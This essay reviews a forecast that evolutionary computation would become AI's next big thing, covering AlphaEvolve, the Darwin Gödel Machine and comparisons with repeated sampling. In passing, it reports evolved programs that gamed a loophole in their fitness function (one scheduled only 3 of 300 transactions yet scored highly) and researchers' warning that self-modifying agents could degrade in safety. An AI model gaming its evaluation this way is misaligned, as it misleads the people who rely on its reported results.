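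These replies are reasonable, but the shortcuts would have to reduce the computation by 14 orders of magnitude to match a single training run from 2025. Relying on shortcuts also weakens the argument from nature. Evolution on Earth shows that the full process works, but engineers might remove something essential when they shorten it, so evidence that a shortened version works has to come from experiments.

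### The only planet we can observe

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a subtler objection in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Intelligence has to evolve on a planet before anyone there can ask how it happened, so whoever asks will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their planet, however rarely it does so.

Human existence proves that evolution can produce intelligence, but it may not be evidence of how often this happens. Suppose intelligence evolves on either one in a hundred Earth-like planets or one in a trillion, and the universe is big enough to contain some intelligent life in either case. Anyone who considers the question will be living on a planet where intelligence evolved. Since this would be true under both hypotheses, observing it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

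If only one planet in a trillion succeeds, the estimate of 10⁴¹ operations covers only a single, extremely lucky run. Someone who started again from the same conditions should expect to need about a trillion runs, or 10⁵³ operations.

Other intelligent animals provide a partial reply. The ancestors of octopuses and humans separated more than 500 million years ago, yet octopuses can solve puzzles and learn from experience. Human observers would inevitably find that their own ancestors had evolved intelligence, but their existence didn't depend on octopuses doing so too. This suggests that considerable intelligence is not a fluke once simple nervous systems exist. The earlier steps may still have been flukes, and no octopus has developed language or science. Early flukes would matter less to programmers, though, because they don't have to evolve complex cells first.

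One can also reply with the self-indication assumption, a philosophical principle that people should treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. In the example above, intelligent life is ten billion times as common on the optimistic hypothesis, so its odds would rise by the same factor. Critics object that this reasoning would make people almost certain that the universe is crowded before looking at it. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that other evidence defuses their own objection either wholly or moderately, depending on how such disputes are resolved.

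### Evolution without a goal

EC normally works towards a target someone has chosen. Natural evolution has no target, and the traits that help organisms reproduce change with their surroundings. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, whose work strongly influenced Clune, argue that this difference is crucial for ambitious goals. Their example is a scientist who tries to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. Every bacterium scores zero, so the scientist can't tell which to select.

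Even when scores do vary, they may reward the wrong things, because the stepping stones to a remarkable result seldom resemble it. Clune points out that the microwave oven came out of radar technology, and a program that rewarded engineers for heating food faster would not have funded radar. Natural evolution kept its stepping stones because they were useful for something else at the time. New species also created opportunities for others. Gazelles, for example, made it possible for cheetahs to survive, and cheetahs did the same for the microbes inside them.

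Researchers in EC have found ways to search without a fixed target. Lehman and Stanley's novelty search ignores the goal and selects candidates that behave differently from earlier ones. When Such and colleagues added it to their genetic algorithm, the algorithm got a robot through a maze where the ordinary version had been trapped in a dead end. Quality-diversity algorithms, which Clune helped to develop, look for the best candidate of each kind, such as the fastest tall robot and the fastest short one. If a variant of the tall robot turns out to be short and faster than the current best short robot, it takes that robot's place, much as radar technology came to be used in microwave ovens.

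These methods address the complaint that EC can only optimize a fixed score, but they have not reproduced the growth of complexity seen on Earth. Clune doubts that rewarding novelty alone will ever do so. He also notes that the environment has to keep changing, since no amount of practice at Go would teach a program to write poetry. POET changes its environments, but the original version could vary only the hills, gaps and obstacles on a course. Clune left open what a more powerful version should reward when inventing new environments.

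A fixed target can also lead much further than the IQ test for bacteria suggests if it gives useful feedback from the start. Language models spend most of their training predicting the next word in a text, and even a very bad model can get slightly better at that. The text is also full of human knowledge and reasoning, so these models do not have to rediscover what evolution and culture have already produced.

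## What became of the forecast

Sipper and colleagues forecast much wider use of evolutionary computation in the "near future" but did not say how to measure use, so no later figure can settle exactly whether they were right. A reasonable test is whether many organizations outside the research community came to rely on evolutionary algorithms within about five years, which is already a generous reading of "near future". To be "The Next Big Thing", evolutionary computation would also have to become about as prominent as deep learning was in 2017.

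### Reception

The editorial itself attracted little attention. Crossref, which records citations between scholarly publications, counted 19 by April 2026, or about two a year. Two papers that Sipper co-wrote, *EC-KitY* (Sipper, Halperin and colleagues, 2022) and *A Melting Pot of Evolution and Learning* (Sipper, Elyasaf and colleagues, 2023), cite it for a list of EC's benefits. They keep seven of the original twelve in almost the same words, but drop ease of learning, parallel computing, stopping early and the claim about needing little data. The point about combining EC with other techniques has moved from the list to become the main argument. Sipper and his colleagues write that EC's strengths "often dovetail with weak points" of machine learning, which is why more and more researchers combine the two.

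No critic seems to have answered the editorial directly, but people writing about the whole field raised doubts. Graham Kendall, who works on optimization, asked in a 2018 position paper whether EC was evolving fast enough. He pointed out that the field was about 60 years old, yet companies and home users had adopted it much less than 3D printing, which was about 35 years old.

### Similar forecasts

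Other researchers in EC were as hopeful as Sipper. Miikkulainen (2019), in *Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation*, called EC the likely "next deep learning". Deep learning was an old idea that took off once computers were fast enough, and he thought a million-fold increase in computing power would now do the same for EC. He also argued that gradient methods climb a single hill from wherever they start, while a population explores many hills at once and combines the partial solutions it finds. One of his examples was a metal-casting schedule with a billion variables, although the algorithm that solved it relied on steps designed for that problem.

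Stephanie Forrest made a similar prediction in 2021, when ASU News quoted her saying that "vast computing resources" had left EC "poised to provide the next generation of advances in AI". Wolfgang Banzhaf, who holds a chair in genetic programming at Michigan State University, gave a lecture whose title asked whether evolutionary machine learning was AI's next frontier. In *Evolutionary Machine Learning*, he begins with Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which holds that general methods able to exploit more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. EC and gradient training are both such methods, so Sutton's lesson gives no reason to expect EC in particular to win.

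AI's next major advance came from the transformer, which Google researchers had introduced in June 2017, before the editorial appeared. In this neural network design, each word of a text can draw information directly from the others. Over the next five years, companies used gradients to train ever larger transformers to predict text, and the resulting language models gained the prominence that Sipper and his co-authors had expected for EC. The extra computing power that Miikkulainen and Forrest were counting on became available, but most of it went into deep learning.

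### Sipper's turn to combination

By 2023 Sipper was working on both evolutionary computation and machine learning. The survey from that year covers eight projects by his group, all combining the two, and concludes that they "reinforce each other to form a powerful alliance".

In one project, Raz Lapid and Sipper evolved activation functions, the simple functions through which each layer of a neural network passes its results. Most designers use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Lapid and Sipper bred alternatives in three separate populations, one each for the input, hidden and output layers. Each candidate is a list of whole numbers that encodes a short chain of operations. For example, one list encodes the instructions to multiply *x* by −1, raise *e* to that power, add 1, and divide 1 by the result, which gives 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a classic activation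 function called the sigmoid. A mutation might replace the addition with a multiplication. To score candidates, the algorithm takes one function from each population, builds a network with them, and measures how well the network classifies images.

Lapid and Sipper compared evolving three populations together with using standard functions, random functions and evolution in a single population. Their method worked well for finding activation functions on four collections of small images, such as handwritten digits and items of clothing, though the survey gives no accuracy figures. These images are easy to classify, so the result is weak evidence about large networks. The method does divide the work sensibly, because evolution picks the functions, where there is no obvious gradient to follow, and gradient training sets the weights.

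The other project used evolved formulas as classifiers. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a data set, and it normally predicts a number. To predict a category, Sipper evolved one formula per category and chose the category whose formula gave the highest output. For example, if the formulas for three species of flower return 2, 1 and 0 for one flower, the classifier picks the first species. In two of Sipper's three versions, the formulas for each category evolve separately. The third, ClaSyCo, scores each formula alongside the previous generation's best formulas for the other categories. It converts their outputs into probabilities, which are 67%, 24% and 9% in the flower example, and rewards a formula when the correct category gets a high probability.

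Sipper tested the three versions on 162 data sets against a deep neural network and two leading methods based on decision trees, XGBoost and LightGBM. The editorial had lacked this kind of direct comparison. Sipper and colleagues describe the evolved classifiers as "competitive", which is a respectable result for formulas but not an advantage over deep learning.

Three of the remaining projects concern attacks on neural networks. The group also built EC-KitY, a free Python toolkit for evolutionary algorithms that works with scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library. A basic run takes three lines of code, plus the lines that load the toolkit. In a course the group taught, 48 students used it for 22 projects, including programs that play blackjack and Super Mario. This somewhat supports the editorial's claim that non-experts can learn EC easily, although these students had expert teachers.

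### AlphaEvolve

The strongest case for the forecast comes from language-model-guided evolution, in which a large language model writes the variations and an automatic test selects among them. Google DeepMind published an early system, FunSearch, in 2023. It evolved single functions of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from its model. A white paper by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), *AlphaEvolve*, describes a successor of the same name that can evolve files of several hundred lines with only thousands of samples.

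One of its test problems was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The user supplies a complete program, which can be very crude, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator. Here the evaluator would run the program, check that no circles overlap and add up the radii.

In each round, AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from a database of earlier programs, along with several others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores and instructions. The language model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage from the parent's code and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the new program and stores it with its score. The database favors programs that score well but also preserves variety, partly with a quality-diversity technique.

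Mutations are the main change from older genetic programming. In the six-bit example, a mutation flipped a bit at random. In an illustration from the white paper, the language model takes the code of an image classifier with 86.2% accuracy, identifies its network as too small, and enlarges it. Novikov and colleagues point out that researchers used to write mutation rules by hand, which was difficult, and that these rules could miss important features of a problem. A language model has already learned a great deal about how people write and improve programs.

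AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49 when applied twice. The result was the first improvement of this kind in 56 years. AlphaEvolve found it by evolving a search program that itself followed gradients. It started with a standard gradient-based optimizer and, over 15 mutations, changed how the optimizer measured errors, added noise and chose its starting point.

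Across more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. Some of the improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 spheres so that they all touched a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record.

Google also adopted an evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources that would otherwise sit idle. Google preferred this rule to one from deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and because engineers could read and debug it. This directly supports the editorial's point about readable solutions, with a comparison to deep learning that the editorial lacked. Another evolved rule made a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by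 1%.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed uses well beyond Google's own computers. The system improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, reducing mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It also raised the share of power-grid problems for which a neural network could find a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. The company FM Logistic used it to improve delivery routes by 10.4%. Google Cloud has made AlphaEvolve generally available after a private preview. Others have built open versions, including *CodeEvolve* (2025), which matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

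### Agents that rewrite their own code

People write the software that runs AlphaEvolve's search. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), on which Clune was a senior author, applied evolution to part of that software. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea for an AI that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible to find, so the Darwin version makes a change and tests the result.

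It evolves coding agents, programs that let a language model read, edit and run code. The first agent has just two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive, favoring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The child goes into the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

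After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The evolved agents had learned to edit files more precisely and to make several attempts before choosing the best. These improvements also carried over to a newer language model. Using this model, the original agent solved 19% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

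The best agent's ancestry included two dips in performance, so a search that rejected every dip would have missed that path. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version without an archive, and it did worse. But that version always built on the latest agent, however bad, so the experiment does not show that an archive beats keeping only the best agent so far.

The language model inside the agents and the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues confined the agents to isolated environments and warned that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could make an agent's behavior worse with each generation. Later systems mostly refine the search. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its evolution by measuring how productive whole family lines are, and *Mendel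 Gödel Machine* (2026) continues the series.

### Evolution against repeated sampling

A language model that can write a strong program in one attempt might do nearly as well as the full evolutionary system by writing thousands of programs from scratch and keeping the best one. That procedure has selection but no inheritance, so comparing it with the full system shows how much evolution adds.

Novikov and colleagues ran a test of this kind on two problems, repeatedly giving the model the same starting program. Their full system did better on both. Comparisons by other researchers in 2026 were less favorable to evolution. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) spent $20 per method on each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, a sophisticated evolutionary system, on four problems.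 A method that showed the model a random selection of earlier working programs did so on six. The study ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck may have affected some of these results.

How people framed a problem mattered more than which search method they used. On one problem, where a lower value is better, AlphaEvolve and all the methods in the study improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers restated the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, every method they tested reached 0.3482, a gain about twenty times as large. People still do much of this framing. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported that most of its mathematical experiments took only hours to set up, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

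The most careful comparison of evolutionary search with independent sampling is in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026). Tokens are the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes, and they largely determine what a run costs. An evolutionary prompt has to include earlier programs, so each attempt uses about six times as many tokens as one that starts from scratch. Giving both methods the same number of attempts therefore lets evolution use many more tokens. The paper tested three evolutionary systems against independent sampling on five tasks, allowing each side the same number of tokens.

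| Task | Evolution's lead over independent sampling |
|---|---|
| Placing points so that no three form a small triangle | 23% to 28% |
| Planning data transfers between cloud servers | −1% to 5% |
| Packing circles | 1% to 4% |
| Scheduling database transactions | 2% to 4% |
| Scheduling work for language models | 0% |

These leads may understate evolution's advantage, because its scores were still rising at the end of the comparison while sampling had mostly leveled off. The scheduling figures, however, exclude programs that exploited a loophole in their fitness function, as Sims's falling creatures did. Before Oved and colleagues checked for such programs, one evolutionary system appeared to be five times as good as sampling at scheduling transactions, but its winning program had scheduled only 3 of the 300. In the worst run, the 69 top-ranked programs all used the same trick.

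Inheritance can still help in a much simpler form. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, ask a language model for up to 512 edits to the best program so far, keep the best one and repeat. This clearly beat repeated sampling on circle packing, but not on a problem about sets of numbers. With a fairly small open model, it set a published record for the 26 circles in under five hours. The radii added up to 2.63598, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. The method did not need an archive or measures to encourage diversity.

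Beck and colleagues call their method "a simple evolutionary algorithm", and it has inheritance, variation and selection. But it climbs one hill at a time, an approach Miikkulainen expected populations to improve on. The method's success is better evidence for the basic evolutionary loop than for the elaborate techniques EC researchers have built around it.

Traditional EC can still sometimes beat a language model. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026), researchers looked for codes that protect quantum computers from errors. A genetic algorithm scored 1,037 on a measure of how much information the codes could hold, while language-model-guided evolution scored 704 and needed 15 times as many evaluations. But the measure ignored how well the codes corrected errors. When the researchers took error correction into account, another genetic algorithm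 found codes only a third as good as the language model's best on two of the code sizes.

### Who deserves the credit

AlphaEvolve counts as EC by any ordinary definition. Novikov and colleagues place it in the tradition of genetic programming, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls its evaluator a "fitness function". Organizations that use it are therefore using EC, often on the kinds of problems the editorial listed, such as design and automatic program improvement.

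But the variations come from a model trained by gradient descent on text and code that people wrote, and AlphaEvolve works better as that model improves. One way to divide the credit is to remove each part in turn, and by that test the language model deserves most of it. Without the language model, AlphaEvolve would be genetic programming, which researchers had used for decades without achieving such a broad range of results. Without evolution, it would be repeated sampling, which came within about 5% of the evolutionary systems in 12 of the 15 comparisons by Oved and colleagues.

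The test is rough, since computers also became much faster over those decades. 5% is also a lot in record-breaking mathematics, where the latest circle-packing record beat AlphaEvolve's by less than 0.01%. Evolution can matter a great deal to someone who needs the best possible answer, even if they could get a good one without it.

The forecast's timing is harder to defend. FunSearch appeared six years after the editorial and AlphaEvolve eight, and both depended on deep learning first producing language models that could write useful code. Fine-tuning language models with evolution strategies also required deep learning to produce those models first. Of the twelve benefits of EC in the editorial, its ability to work well with neural networks best explains this growth.
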